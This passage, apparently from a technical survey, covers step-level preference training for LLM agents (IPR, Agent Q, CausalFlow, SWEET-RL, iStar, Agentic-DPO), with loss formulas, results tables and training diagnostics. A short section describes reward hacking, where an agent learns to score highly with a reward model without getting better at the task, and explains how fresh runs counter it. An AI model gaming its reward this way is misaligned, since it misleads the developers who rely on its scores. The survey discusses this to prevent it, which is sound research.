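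The labels agreed with this rule at most 82% of the time, and the rate depended on the scorer. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B gave better labels than the smaller models with the same number of rollouts. Five rollouts worked about as well as larger samples.

The 82% accuracy applies only to pairs with a gap of more than 0.35, but the threshold for training on WebShop was 0.01. The training data could therefore include all pairs with gaps between 0.01 and 0.35, where luck has the most influence. The labels the agent learned from were probably well below 82% accurate, though nobody has measured this.

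Some of the disagreements may not be errors, however. The rule assumes that the agent acts perfectly after the action being scored, while the rollouts show what an imperfect agent achieves. If a search returns the ideal product last, below nine plausible alternatives, the rule gives the search full marks. Rollouts from an agent that usually clicks near the top will give it a low score, which may be more useful for training that agent.

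### The cost, and two ways to reduce it

Gao and colleagues ran ETO and IPR on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and recorded the resources each one used. The figures for IPR cover only its step-level part.

| | ETO | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | about 30,000 | about 750,000 |
| Time to generate data | 1 h 7 min | 6 h 13 min |
| Time to train | 13 min | 26 min |

IPR needed 25 times as many calls but took less than six times as long to generate its data, because many rollouts can run at once. According to Gao and colleagues, most of the time went on resetting the simulated house and replaying actions until it reached the right state, so the model's speed was not the main limit.

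On WebShop, where episodes are shorter, Xiong and colleagues needed 1 hour for SFT, 2.5 hours for ETO and 5.3 hours for three rounds of IPR.

The number of rollout turns grows roughly with the square of an episode's length, since a longer run has more steps to score and each rollout takes longer to finish. If rollouts last as long as the expert's run, scoring two actions five times at every step of a 10-step run takes about 450 turns. A 64-turn run, the average in the software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, takes about 20,000 turns to score.

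Training a model to predict rollout outcomes can reduce the number of rollouts needed. Xiong and colleagues collected 70,000 WebShop actions by Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B agents, scored them with rollouts, and trained a Llama-2-7B model to reproduce the scores. They then used this step-reward model instead of rollouts to score actions. The table gives the average reward, out of 100, of the agents they trained.

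| Source of step scores | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ETO) | 67.4 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Step-reward model | 68.9 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Rollouts | 71.3 | 72.2 | 72.0 |

With 200 test tasks, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance, but the order is the same for all three agents. The result for Llama-3-8B is the most encouraging, since the reward model was not trained on any of that agent's actions. The comparison with ETO overstates the reward model's benefit, though, because IPR also differs from ETO in its pairs and its loss. The reward model saves no computation the first time, because its 70,000 training scores came from rollouts, but it becomes worthwhile when developers train several agents in the same environment. Xiong and colleagues trained it on a single task and do not expect it to work on others.

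A smaller model can also run the rollouts. Xiong, Payani and Fekri used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score steps for models of up to 8 billion parameters. The smaller model only has to rank two steps correctly, so it can be useful even if it succeeds less often than the larger one. Its estimates were about as accurate as the larger model's and took much less time. On their hardest problems, the small model performed too poorly, so they used the model they were training instead. The same limit would apply to agents, since rollouts that nearly always fail can't show which of two actions is better.

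### Labels from tree search

IPR spreads its rollouts evenly along an expert's run, whereas tree search concentrates them on actions that look promising and doesn't need an expert. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) applies Monte Carlo tree search to agents that use websites. Each node of the tree is a web page with the agent's history so far, and each branch is an action the agent could take there.

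At every new page, the agent proposes several actions. A copy of the same base model, acting as a critic, ranks them by repeatedly picking the most useful one and removing it from the list. The search then follows the actions with the best balance between a high average reward so far and few previous visits. When the search reaches an unexplored page, the agent continues until the task ends and receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The search then adds this reward to the running average of every action on the path.

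The value used for training combines both sources:

value of an action = α × average reward in the search + (1 − α) × score from the critic's ranking

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The ranking is useful because many branches get only a few visits, and a success rate based on two or three attempts says little. If the search has tried two actions on the same page and their values differ by more than a threshold, they form a pair.

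These are true step-level pairs, with one action on each side. Both actions come from the agent, so the pairs lack the difference in writing style between expert and agent that may have misled training in ETO. The agent also continues from both actions, although the search directs later attempts toward branches that have had good results.

Putta and colleagues support the method with a theorem that DPO on single actions leads to the optimal policy if the probability that one action is preferred to another is σ(difference in value), with values taken under the optimal policy. Their procedure does not meet this condition, because it always prefers the action with the higher estimated value.

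Step-level labels added little on WebShop. The starting agent bought exactly the right product in 28.6% of tasks. DPO on whole trajectories raised this to 40.6% according to the text and 37.5% according to a figure, and Agent Q added only 0.9 points to the DPO result. Putta and colleagues attribute this to short episodes, which average 6.8 steps in their set-up, so the agent can work out which actions deserve credit from final results. Searching during the task helped much more, raising the starting agent from 28.6% to 48.4% without further training.

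They also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 agent to book tables on the live website OpenTable, where a task takes 13.9 steps on average. Its success rate rose from 18.6% to 67.2% after fine-tuning on successful runs. Further training raised it to 71.8% with DPO on outcome labels alone and to 81.7% with Agent Q.

This ten-point gap is consistent with step labels being more useful in longer episodes. But the two environments also differ in base model and many other ways, and tree search changes which episodes the agent learns from as well as how finely it labels them. Even the final reward on OpenTable was an estimate, because a vision model, GPT-4V, used the last screenshot and the list of actions to judge whether the booking had succeeded.

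### Replacing a suspected action

Song and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might be able to identify the bad step by reading a failed run, but reading alone seems unreliable. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of failures in systems of cooperating agents, on which the best models identified the faulty step in only 14.2% of cases.

CausalFlow tests whether each step of a failed run, except the last, caused the failure. A language model sees the earlier steps, the step itself and a description of the failure, and proposes three corrected versions of the step with as few changes as possible. The program inserts a correction, reruns the later steps and checks the final answer. If any of the three corrections makes the run succeed, the step counts as a cause, and the successful correction with the fewest changes forms a pair with the original step.

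Across four benchmarks, this repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The rate was 52.4% for school maths problems, where a single arithmetic error often causes the failure. It was 21.9% for SealQA Hard, a set of difficult questions that require web searches, where local corrections can't help if the agent never found the necessary information.

The corrected steps keep most of the original wording, so the pairs isolate the error better than two independently written steps would. Bonagiri and colleagues propose these pairs for preference training but did not train a model on them. Such training may not work, because DPO can lower the probability of both texts when the model represents them similarly.

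The test can also wrongly identify a harmless step as a cause of failure. Suppose a step was fine and the agent failed later by bad luck, but would have a 20% chance of success if it tried again from that point. If the later steps vary between attempts, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and the harmless step will be counted as a cause. Rerunning the episode with the original step unchanged would show how often this happens.

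When Bonagiri and colleagues had no program to execute the later steps, as in the web tasks, they used a language model to predict whether the corrected run would succeed. They checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two web benchmarks and found that 90.9% were genuine on SealQA Hard and 86.2% on MedBrowseComp, a set of medical questions.

A more serious problem is that the model proposing corrections could see the right answer, although it was instructed not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered results by 21 points on SealQA Hard, which would be nearly all of the 21.9% repair rate, and by 6 points on MedBrowseComp. It made almost no difference in school maths and slightly improved results in programming. Some corrections in the web tasks may therefore contain knowledge the agent could not have had at that step, and training on them would teach the agent to guess.

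### A critic that sees the solution

Information that the agent lacks can be more useful for judging its actions than for rewriting them. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a critic with access to a reference solution that the agent does not have.

In their main task, the agent has to write a Python function from a rough description and can ask a simulated human for details over up to ten rounds. It then submits its code, which has to pass ten hidden tests. Suppose the agent asks what the function should return for an empty list. Whether this was a good question is hard to judge from the conversation alone, but a critic that can see the reference code can check whether the function treats empty lists specially.

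Zhou and colleagues train the critic on pairs of whole conversations with different final rewards. Its score for one turn is

score = average over the turn's tokens of log [critic's probability / initial model's probability]

where both models see the conversation and the reference solution. The training loss is like that of DPO on trajectories. It raises the total score of the better conversation relative to that of the worse one. In the second stage, the agent writes 16 possible replies at each turn of the stored conversations, and the critic ranks them. One reply from the top half and one from the bottom half, both picked at random, form a step-level pair for DPO. This stage needs no further contact with the human or the environment.

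| Method, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Functions that pass all tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning on successful runs | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL, total instead of average over tokens | 3.6% |

The test set has 1,000 tasks, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the six-point lead over trajectory-level DPO. The lead disappears when the critic isn't given the solution. But access to the solution alone is not enough. When Zhou and colleagues gave it to an untrained language model and had the model choose between replies, this helped only a little because the length and format of the replies swayed its choices.

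The last row of the table shows another collapse in step-level training. Without the average over tokens, the agent's replies got shorter and shorter until it could solve almost nothing. The agent generated all 16 candidates itself, and the other settings were the ones that had worked, so a flaw in the scores was enough to cause the collapse. ETO's collapse could have had a similar cause, but nobody has reported how long that agent's actions were.

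The critic also needs plenty of data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL scored 27.6%, below trajectory-level DPO's 30.6%. With 9,000, SWEET-RL scored 41.6% and trajectory-level DPO scored 30.9%.

### Step rewards hidden in trajectory pairs

SWEET-RL relies on the fact that a model trained to rank whole runs also assigns a score to each step, as Rafailov and colleagues had shown for DPO. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use this fact without any reference solution. In their method, iStar, a second model learns from pairs of good and bad runs with the DPO loss, and the reward for a step is

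step reward = β · log [second model's probability of the action / agent's probability of the action]

where the agent's probability comes from its most recent saved version. A positive reward means that the second model, having compared good and bad runs, finds the action more likely than the agent did.

Liu and colleagues use these rewards in online reinforcement learning rather than turning them into step-level pairs. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and both models learn from the new attempts. For each attempt, they calculate how far its final reward is above or below the average for the eight. They do the same for each action using the step rewards, then add the two numbers. An action therefore gets the most credit when its step reward is high and the attempt succeeded.

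On WebShop, the agent trained with iStar made a perfect purchase in 86.5% of tasks, averaged over three training runs. The same reinforcement learning algorithm without step rewards reached 77.4%. GiGPO, an online method that compares actions taken in identical situations, reached 84.1%, but its results varied by about four points between runs, so iStar's lead over it is uncertain. In VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes and can get permanently stuck, iStar raised success from 86.3% to 91.7%.

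Further experiments, with one training run each, suggest that these rewards work better per step than per token. On WebShop, the version with one reward per step scored 89.1%, while a version that rewarded every token separately scored 82.0%. Adding the step rewards directly to the final reward, before comparing attempts, gave 81.3%.

The losses in iStar and SWEET-RL depend only on the total over a run, so neither method measures the value of a single step. Many ways of dividing the total among the steps fit equally well. If the two hair-treatment runs were the only data, a critic could assign the whole penalty to the harmless thought about the price. Only other runs, in which an agent has a similar thought and then selects the option, would correct this. This may be why SWEET-RL did badly with 3,000 conversations. iStar avoids this shortage of data by collecting new runs throughout training.

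New runs also protect against reward hacking, where a model learns to earn high scores from the reward model without getting better at the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that noisy step rewards in online training often lead to this problem. In iStar, runs that score well but fail the task become the losing side of new pairs, and training on them can correct the reward model's error.

### What the environment has to allow

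The methods differ most in what they require from the environment. Song and colleagues' trajectory pairs need only a score at the end of each episode.

| Method | Must return to the middle of an episode | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| IPR | yes | expert runs and an agent that sometimes succeeds |
| Agent Q | yes | freedom to try many actions, including bad ones |
| CausalFlow | yes, or a model that predicts the result | a check on the final answer and a model that can correct steps |
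| SWEET-RL | no | a reference solution and thousands of scored runs |
| iStar | no | access to the environment throughout training |

A program can easily return to the middle of a WebShop episode by restarting it and repeating the same clicks, which always lead to the same pages. Doing this in ALFWorld is possible but slow, as Gao and colleagues' timings show. It may be impossible on a live website, where a restaurant table that was available during the first attempt may be gone by the second. Putta and colleagues acknowledge that real websites don't always let an agent undo its actions, and they warn about letting an agent search freely where a mistake could send money or private information to the wrong place.

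Conversations have the same difficulty. A person who answers the same question twice may word the answer differently or lose patience, so two rollouts from the same point no longer start from the same situation. Zhou and colleagues used stored conversations because new ones with real people are expensive. Their critic needs a reference solution, but training data often includes one. WebShop, for example, records which product and options each instruction describes, and a critic could use that information to judge a search or a click without running extra episodes.

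## Settings and loss terms that keep step-level training stable

Step labels can also come from an expert run, without rollouts, a critic or a final reward. In *Agentic-DPO*, Yixiong Chen and Alan Yuille (2026) assume that the expert chose the better action. They train on true step-level pairs, with one action on each side, as Song and colleagues did when their WebShop agent collapsed. Much of their method is designed to prevent instability, and their experiments remove several of these precautions in turn.

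### Training on the agent's likeliest mistake

1. Fine-tune the model on the expert runs and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. Take a batch of steps from the expert runs. At each step, sample four actions from the current agent without carrying any of them out.
3. Discard any sample that the parser (the program that turns the agent's text into a command) can't read, and any that matches the expert's action. If no samples remain, skip the step.
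4. Of the remaining samples, reject the one to which the agent gives the highest probability. The expert's action is the preferred one.
5. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss plus an SFT term.
6. Go back to stage 2 with the updated agent, for five rounds in total.

Suppose a customer-service agent has to identify a customer. The expert looks the customer up by name and postcode. Two of the agent's samples do the same, one searches by email address and one is malformed. In the resulting pair, the search by name and postcode is the chosen action and the search by email is the rejected one.

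Stage 3 concentrates training on steps where the agent is unsure or wrong. If the agent agrees with the expert 90% of the time at a step, all four samples match the expert's action in about two cases out of three, and the step produces no pair. If it agrees half the time, the step produces a pair in 94% of cases. In the experiments, two to four samples worked better than one, and further samples added little.

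The rounds keep the rejected actions up to date, since an agent that has stopped making a mistake learns little from seeing it rejected again. Xiong, Payani and Fekri also refresh their step-level pairs periodically when they train models to reason. In *Agentic-DPO*, the best number of rounds depended on model size. A 9-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and then levelled off, while a 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds before it began to overfit.

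Once the parser has extracted the agent's decision, the program also writes the expert's and the agent's actions in the same format. This removes most of the differences in style between them, which may have skewed ETO's step-level training. Some differences remain in replies to customers, where the wording is part of the action, so two polite versions of the same question presumably count as different actions.

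All the pairs start from situations the expert reached, so training never covers the situations that the agent's own mistakes lead to. Chen and Yuille call this the main difference from online reinforcement learning.

### The SFT term

The training loss for one pair is

loss = DPO loss − λ · log π(expert's action | history), with λ = 0.5

DPO tends to make both actions less probable. The SFT term counteracts this by rewarding a high probability for the expert's action, regardless of the rejected action's probability. Xiong and colleagues included an SFT term in IPR for the same reason. They add that an agent usually has far more wrong actions available than right ones, so probability lost by the right action is likely to go to a wrong one.

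In *Agentic-DPO*, the SFT term has much more weight than the DPO term. The method divides β by the square root of the length of the longer action, in tokens:

effective β = 0.008 / √(length of the longer action)

For a 64-token action, the effective β is 0.001. At the start of training, DPO therefore pushes the expert's action up and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.0005 each, while the SFT term pushes the expert's action up with a weight of 0.5. If the code averages the SFT loss over tokens, as many training programs do, the SFT push is still about 16 times as strong as DPO's.

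The length scaling stops long actions from dominating training. If every token's log-probability shifted by the same amount, a 144-token reply would produce nine times the margin of a 16-token tool call without scaling, and three times the margin with it.

The table shows results on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, when Chen and Yuille left out parts of the method. The altered version renames tools, adds irrelevant ones or otherwise changes the instructions without changing the right decision. "Rewriting" means training on several formats of the same decision. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

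| Training | Qwen3.5-2B, original | Qwen3.5-2B, altered | Gemma3-4B, original | Gemma3-4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.1 ± 3.2 | 52.3 ± 3.0 | 65.4 ± 3.5 | 50.1 ± 3.8 |
| SFT with rewriting | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 81.1 ± 2.8 | 72.4 ± 2.8 | 70.1 ± 3.1 |
| Full method | 90.9 ± 1.3 | 85.5 ± 1.5 | 76.5 ± 1.8 | 72.8 ± 2.1 |
| No SFT term after the warm-up | 72.5 ± 4.2 | 68.2 ± 4.5 | 62.5 ± 4.8 | 58.1 ± 5.2 |
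| No rewriting | 88.0 ± 1.4 | 76.6 ± 1.9 | 74.4 ± 3.1 | 64.0 ± 3.9 |
| No SFT warm-up | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the continuing SFT term, accuracy on the original tasks fell by 18 points for Qwen and 14 for Gemma, and the spread of results across the three runs about tripled.

The optimiser may have made this worse. With AdamW, even a small DPO gradient produces full-sized updates when DPO is the only term in the loss. When the SFT term is present, the same gradient accounts for only a small part of each update. Chen and Yuille do not name their optimiser, but ETO, IPR and HPL all used AdamW. If they did too, removing the SFT term would have strengthened the DPO part of the update and removed the support for the expert's action.

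The ablations don't show how much of the improvement comes from the pairs, because the full method keeps training on expert actions through all five rounds and so receives more SFT updates than the warm-up alone provides. The table doesn't include a run with the same number of updates and no DPO term, which would answer the question.

The zeros in the last row are harder to explain. Training without a warm-up lowered the Qwen model's score on the original tasks from 45.2% to zero. According to *Agentic-DPO*, the agent's samples drifted out of the required format before the preference signal could take effect. But the method discards unreadable samples, so they should not have affected training. Both models scored exactly zero, which may point to a mismatch between the output format and the parser.

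### Why the SFT and DPO gradients agree at the start

Chen and Yuille prove that the two loss terms initially push the agent in the same direction. They treat each step as a choice from a fixed list of actions. The model gives every action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Suppose the agent in the hair-treatment task has found the right product and gives a probability of 60% to buying at once, 30% to selecting the option and 10% to going back. The expert selects the option, so the expert's probability is 1 for that action and 0 for the other two. An SFT update changes each action's score in proportion to the expert's probability minus the agent's.

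A DPO pair raises the score of the expert's action by an amount proportional to β/2 and lowers the score of the rejected action by the same amount. Now let the rejected action be a random draw from the agent. It is "buy" 60% of the time and "go back" 10% of the time. In the other 30% it is the expert's own action, and the two pushes cancel. The average over many draws matches the SFT update, apart from the factor β/2:

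| Action | Agent's probability | SFT | DPO, random rejected action | DPO, likeliest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the option | 30% | +0.7 | +0.7 · β/2 | +1 · β/2 |
| Buy | 60% | −0.6 | −0.6 · β/2 | −1 · β/2 |
| Go back | 10% | −0.1 | −0.1 · β/2 | 0 |

With π_ref for the agent's starting probabilities and q for the expert's, the general result is

SFT gradient = π_ref − q

average DPO gradient = (β/2) · (π_ref − q)

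Training moves against the gradient, so the signs in the table are reversed. The last column shows the rule *Agentic-DPO* uses. Its direction differs from SFT's, but a second proof shows that a small enough update still brings the agent closer to the expert.

The result applies only to the start of training and assumes that the scores can move independently. In a real language model, all the scores depend on the same weights, which makes likelihood displacement possible. If the two gradients agreed throughout training, removing the SFT term would mainly change the size of the updates. The drop of 14 to 18 points suggests that they diverge later.

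The SFT and DPO terms also differ when the agent is nearly certain of the expert's action. At a probability of 99%, the SFT gradient on that action's score shrinks to 0.01. The gradient from a DPO pair at the same step still has its full initial weight, though such pairs are rare because all four samples usually match the expert. This may explain how a DPO term with so little weight can add to SFT.

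### Rewriting the same decision in several formats

Even when the expert's action and the rejected one share a format, training can teach the agent to rely on the wrong feature. If the rejected action in many pairs is a call to a tool named "find_user", the agent may learn to avoid that string even when the tool is the right choice.

Chen and Yuille counter this with what they call policy-preserving augmentation. At each update, the program writes the history and both actions in one of four formats, chosen at random: the original, one with a different syntax for tool calls, one with renamed tools, and one with both changes. In the customer-service benchmark, for example, "find_user_id_by_name_zip" becomes "lookup_customer_by_name_zip" in both the tool list and the actions. A separate rewrite inserts a failed tool call into the history and keeps the expert's next action, so the agent also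 practises carrying on after an error.

The argument for rewriting splits the margin in two:

margin = part due to the decision + part due to the format

The first part is the same in every format. If the second part pushes in directions that vary by format, it averages out over many updates, and the agent learns mainly from the decision. *Agentic-DPO* assumes that the four formats are balanced enough for this to happen.

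Leaving out the rewriting lowered performance by two to three points on the original StableToolBench tasks and by about nine on the altered ones. The rewriting therefore improves robustness more than ordinary performance, and it does much less than the SFT term to prevent a collapse.

How much the preference pairs contribute to robustness is uncertain. In a separate test on seven kinds of alteration that the training formats did not cover, the full method scored 86.9% and SFT with rewriting scored 61.2% (standard deviation 21.9 points). In the ablation table, SFT with rewriting scored 81.1% on all nine kinds of alteration. The pairs added about 4 points or about 26, depending on which figure is right.

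### Results on customer service

In τ-bench retail, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses a shop's tools to handle requests. The baselines include group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that compares several attempts at the same task. The table gives success rates in percent for three sizes of Qwen3.5.

| Method | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0 ± 2.0 | 20.4 ± 2.1 | 21.7 ± 2.2 |
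| SFT with rewriting | 22.1 ± 3.1 | 26.5 ± 3.2 | 23.8 ± 4.2 |
| ETO | 28.5 ± 2.2 | 32.6 ± 1.9 | 20.9 ± 11.8 |
| GRPO | 32.1 ± 1.9 | 35.4 ± 1.8 | 40.0 ± 2.5 |
| *Agentic-DPO* | 35.2 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 1.4 | 41.4 ± 3.5 |

With a 9B model, *Agentic-DPO* nearly doubled SFT's success rate and roughly matched GRPO's. Each update took 1.6 times as long as an SFT update, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, which has to play new episodes. The extra time over SFT comes from the additional pass over the rejected action, and the 1.6 figure may not include the time needed to sample candidates.

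ETO did much better than SFT on the two smaller models but became erratic on the largest. One failed run out of three could explain that result, since scores of 27.7, 27.7 and 7.3 would have a mean of 20.9 and a standard deviation of 11.8. Chen and Yuille attribute the instability to the high variance of trajectory-level learning. But ETO, as Song and colleagues designed it, has no SFT term during DPO, so the comparison doesn't show whether *Agentic-DPO* was steadier because it compared single actions or because of its other safeguards.

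### When the expert is wrong

The label in *Agentic-DPO* is only as reliable as the expert. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that applying DPO at each step as if the expert were always right is "not viable when the expert frequently fails". Their expert, GPT-4, solved only about 35% of their WebShop training tasks.

In one example, the task is to find a black wall lamp. GPT-3.5 correctly rules out the first two search results but then clicks on a table lamp, notices the error on the product page, and goes back to the search. If this run served as the expert trajectory, a step-level pair would rank the click on the table lamp above the agent's own action, even if the agent had picked a suitable wall lamp. The next pair would rank going back first, which is a good action that agents seldom see in flawless runs.

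Keeping only the steps where agent and expert disagree also raises the share of expert errors in the data. Suppose the expert errs at 5% of steps, and the agent disagrees at 20% of the steps where the expert is right and 80% of the steps where it is wrong. The preferred action is then wrong in 17% of the pairs. If the agent improves until it disagrees at only 5% of the expert's correct steps, with the 80% rate unchanged, the share rises to 46%. Some of these pairs are harmless because the agent's action may be just as bad. Still, when the expert is unreliable, refreshing the pairs as the agent improves can increase the share of wrong preferences.

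The simplest remedy is to use only successful expert runs. When Lan and colleagues tested this with SFT, training on only the successful GPT-4 runs instead of all of them raised the success rate from 37.2% to 46.4% with their larger WebShop data set and from 53.0% to 61.0% on ScienceWorld. It made no difference with a smaller WebShop set. Filtering also discards the tasks that the expert could not solve, which tend to be the hard ones.

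Lan and colleagues recover some of that material by replaying a failed expert run to several evenly spaced points and letting the agent finish from each. If the agent fails from the start but succeeds from a later point, the expert's actions up to that point were probably useful. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the actions between them were probably harmful. The agent then trains on the useful stretches, using SFT alone. Its WebShop success rate reached 58.4%, compared with 53.6% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the same number of simulations. Adding runs by the weaker GPT-3.5 raised the agent's rate to 62.0%. Because the agent makes only one attempt from each point, some of these judgements must be due to luck.

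For preference pairs, Li and colleagues go further and keep an expert's action only if a language model judges it better than the agent's and taking it turns a failed run into a success. On 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and other tools, the SFT agent answered 35.9% correctly. Training on all 4,126 pairs the judge selected raised this to 43.6%, and training on only the 671 pairs that passed both tests raised it to 49.5%. The last two scores differ by about six questions, which is only moderate evidence for the stricter filter, but the filtered set was also a sixth of the size.

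Their loss was plain DPO on single actions, with β = 0.5 and no SFT term. So step-level training can work without an SFT term, at least when a judge has chosen the steps. Having few pairs probably helped too, because it meant fewer updates.

### Comparing the settings

The table lists *Agentic-DPO* alongside three earlier methods. One of them, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL) by Gao and colleagues, also compares short groups of consecutive actions.

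| Method | What a pair compares | Learning rate | β | SFT term during DPO | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | whole runs | 1e-6 | 0.1 (0.5 on ALFWorld) | no | final reward |
| ETO, gentler step-level version | single actions | 1e-7 | 0.5 | no | final reward |
| IPR | whole runs and suffixes | 1e-5 to 5e-5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | yes | final reward and five rollouts per action |
| HPL | whole runs, suffixes and groups | 1e-6 (3e-6 on ALFWorld) | 0.3 | yes | final reward and five rollouts per group |
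| *Agentic-DPO* | single actions | not stated | 0.008 before length scaling | yes, weight 0.5 | the expert's choice |

The IPR values are the ranges that Xiong and colleagues searched. Even the lowest learning rate in their range is ten times ETO's and a hundred times the rate that kept ETO's step-level version from collapsing. The SFT term probably made such high rates possible, since removing it hurt IPR more than removing either kind of pair. ETO and IPR train for three passes through the data, and HPL trains for one.

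A smaller value in the β column doesn't necessarily mean a looser constraint, because the same β allows a much larger change per action when a pair compares single actions instead of whole runs. *Agentic-DPO* also scales β by action length, which reduces its value of 0.008 to 0.0016 for a 25-token action and to 0.0008 for a 100-token one.

β also has a different job when the loss includes an SFT term. In ETO, it mainly sets the margin at which a pair stops affecting training. The margin at which a pair has lost nine tenths of its weight is 29.4 at ETO's β of 0.1, but about 2,900 at an effective β of 0.001. With two 64-token actions, a margin that large would require every token's probability to change by a factor of roughly ten billion. The pairs in *Agentic-DPO* therefore keep almost their full weight throughout training, and β mainly sets how much they count relative to the SFT term.

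The reference policy also matters. ETO measures drift from the agent at the start of the current round, while *Agentic-DPO* measures it from the SFT agent. Copying β = 0.008 into an ETO-style loss with no SFT term would remove nearly all the restraint that β provides there.

### What to watch during a run

The DPO loss alone can't reveal a collapse, because it goes on falling as long as the margin grows. Four other measurements are cheap enough to record regularly:

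- **Log-probability of the preferred actions**, on training pairs and on some pairs kept out of training. A moderate fall is common in DPO, so the trend matters more than the sign.
- **Margin**, on the same two sets of pairs.
- **Share of invalid actions**, from a few hundred actions sampled at stored histories. This needs a parser but no environment. With 300 samples, a rise from 2% to 10% is easy to see.
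- **Average reward on held-out tasks**, which should be separate from the final test tasks.

The following readings are rules of thumb based on the mechanisms and experiments above.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Margin and reward rise, preferred log-probability holds steady | healthy training | continue |
| Margin rises, preferred log-probability keeps falling | both actions are losing probability | add an SFT term or increase its weight |
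| Invalid actions increase | the agent is losing the action format | return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate |
| Margin rises on training pairs but not on held-out ones | memorisation of individual labels | fewer passes or more varied pairs |
| Margin rises on both sets, reward stays flat or falls | the labels reward style, or the expert's errors | read a sample of pairs and test the margin in another format |
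| Margin and reward barely move | too little training | raise the learning rate in small steps |
| Reward rises for some rounds, then falls | overfitting to the same tasks | keep the best earlier checkpoint and add new tasks |

The final pattern in the table is common. IPR's WebShop score rose to 71.3 in the fourth round and fell to 68.1 in the fifth. When Li and colleagues ran ETO on the easiest GAIA questions, the ETO agent first scored higher than the SFT agent but dropped below it by the third round.

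A single drop in reward may be noise. With 200 WebShop tasks, the standard error is 2 to 3 points, about the size of IPR's drop. Choosing the best of several rounds also inflates the score if the same tasks are used to choose the round and to test it. Xiong and colleagues report the best round for both IPR and ETO, so a developer who repeats either method with separate held-out tasks should expect a somewhat lower score.

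Invalid actions are usually the first thing to check, because an agent that can't write a valid command scores nothing, however good its decisions are. If invalid actions stay rare while the reward falls, the agent is probably choosing worse actions, and the labels are the next thing to check. In *Agentic-DPO*, it also helps to track the share of expert steps that still produce a pair. A falling share means that the agent agrees with the expert more often, and the expert's own mistakes are most likely to be among the remaining disagreements.

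## Mixing levels and comparing groups of actions

A developer can train on trajectory pairs and step pairs together, so that the agent learns what success looks like from whole runs and learns to avoid particular mistakes from local comparisons. When Song and colleagues tried this, their agent scored 64.3 on WebShop, three points lower than with trajectory pairs alone. Xiong and colleagues had better results with IPR. Several later methods compare stretches of a few actions, longer than a step but shorter than a run.

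### IPR's combined loss

IPR's loss adds three terms with equal weight:

loss = DPO loss on whole runs + DPO loss on suffixes + SFT loss on the preferred runs

The SFT term is the strongest at first because it raises the log-probability of the preferred run with a weight of 1, while each DPO term starts with a weight of β/2, or 0.05 to 0.25 for the values of β that Xiong and colleagues searched.

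They then removed one term at a time. The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B.

| Training | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| No trajectory pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| No suffix pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| No SFT term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |
| SFT agent before DPO | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |

Scores fell by 3.3 to 4.9 points without the suffix pairs and by 1.1 to 2.3 points without the trajectory pairs. With 134 to 200 test tasks, the smaller drops could easily be due to chance. On ALFWorld, 2.3 points is three tasks. But all nine removals lowered the score, so each term probably helps a little.

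The ablation may understate the value of comparing whole runs. A suffix pair that starts at step 1 compares two whole runs, so if IPR explores from the first step, as its notation suggests, some whole-run comparisons remain after the ablation removes the trajectory pairs.

Suffix pairs also change which actions get the most training. If an expert run has five steps and every handover yields a pair, the expert's first action appears in one suffix pair and its last action in all five. IPR therefore reinforces the expert's late actions most, whereas DMPO gives more weight to early ones.

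The SFT term matters most on InterCode-SQL. Without it, the agent scored 31.7, far below the 54.9 it started with. The agent writes its queries freely there, so it can go wrong in more ways than on a web page with a few buttons. IPR's high learning rates may also have contributed.

The SFT term alone does not explain IPR's lead over ETO, which appears only when the suffix pairs are included too. IPR without suffix pairs is roughly ETO with an SFT term, and its scores are close to the 67.4, 57.2 and 72.4 that Xiong and colleagues list for ETO. Song and colleagues report the same WebShop figure for ETO, but their SFT agent started about three points higher.

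Local comparisons helped IPR but hurt ETO, possibly because IPR had fairer labels, longer pairs or an SFT term. Neither group of researchers tested these changes separately, so a developer who copies only one of them may not get the same result.

### A mixture without an SFT term

A later experiment on ALFWorld varies one of these differences. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that can call "skills", stored procedures for jobs such as heating an object. A skill can help, but calling one at the wrong moment can disrupt a run that was going well, so the agent has to decide each time whether to call it.

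To build a local pair, Chen and colleagues stop an episode at a point where the agent is uncertain and create two branches, one where the agent must call the skill and one where it must not. The agent then plays both branches to the end. They prefer a successful branch to a failed one, and the shorter branch if both succeed. If both fail, they discard the pair. They also build ordinary trajectory pairs from successful and failed attempts at the same task.

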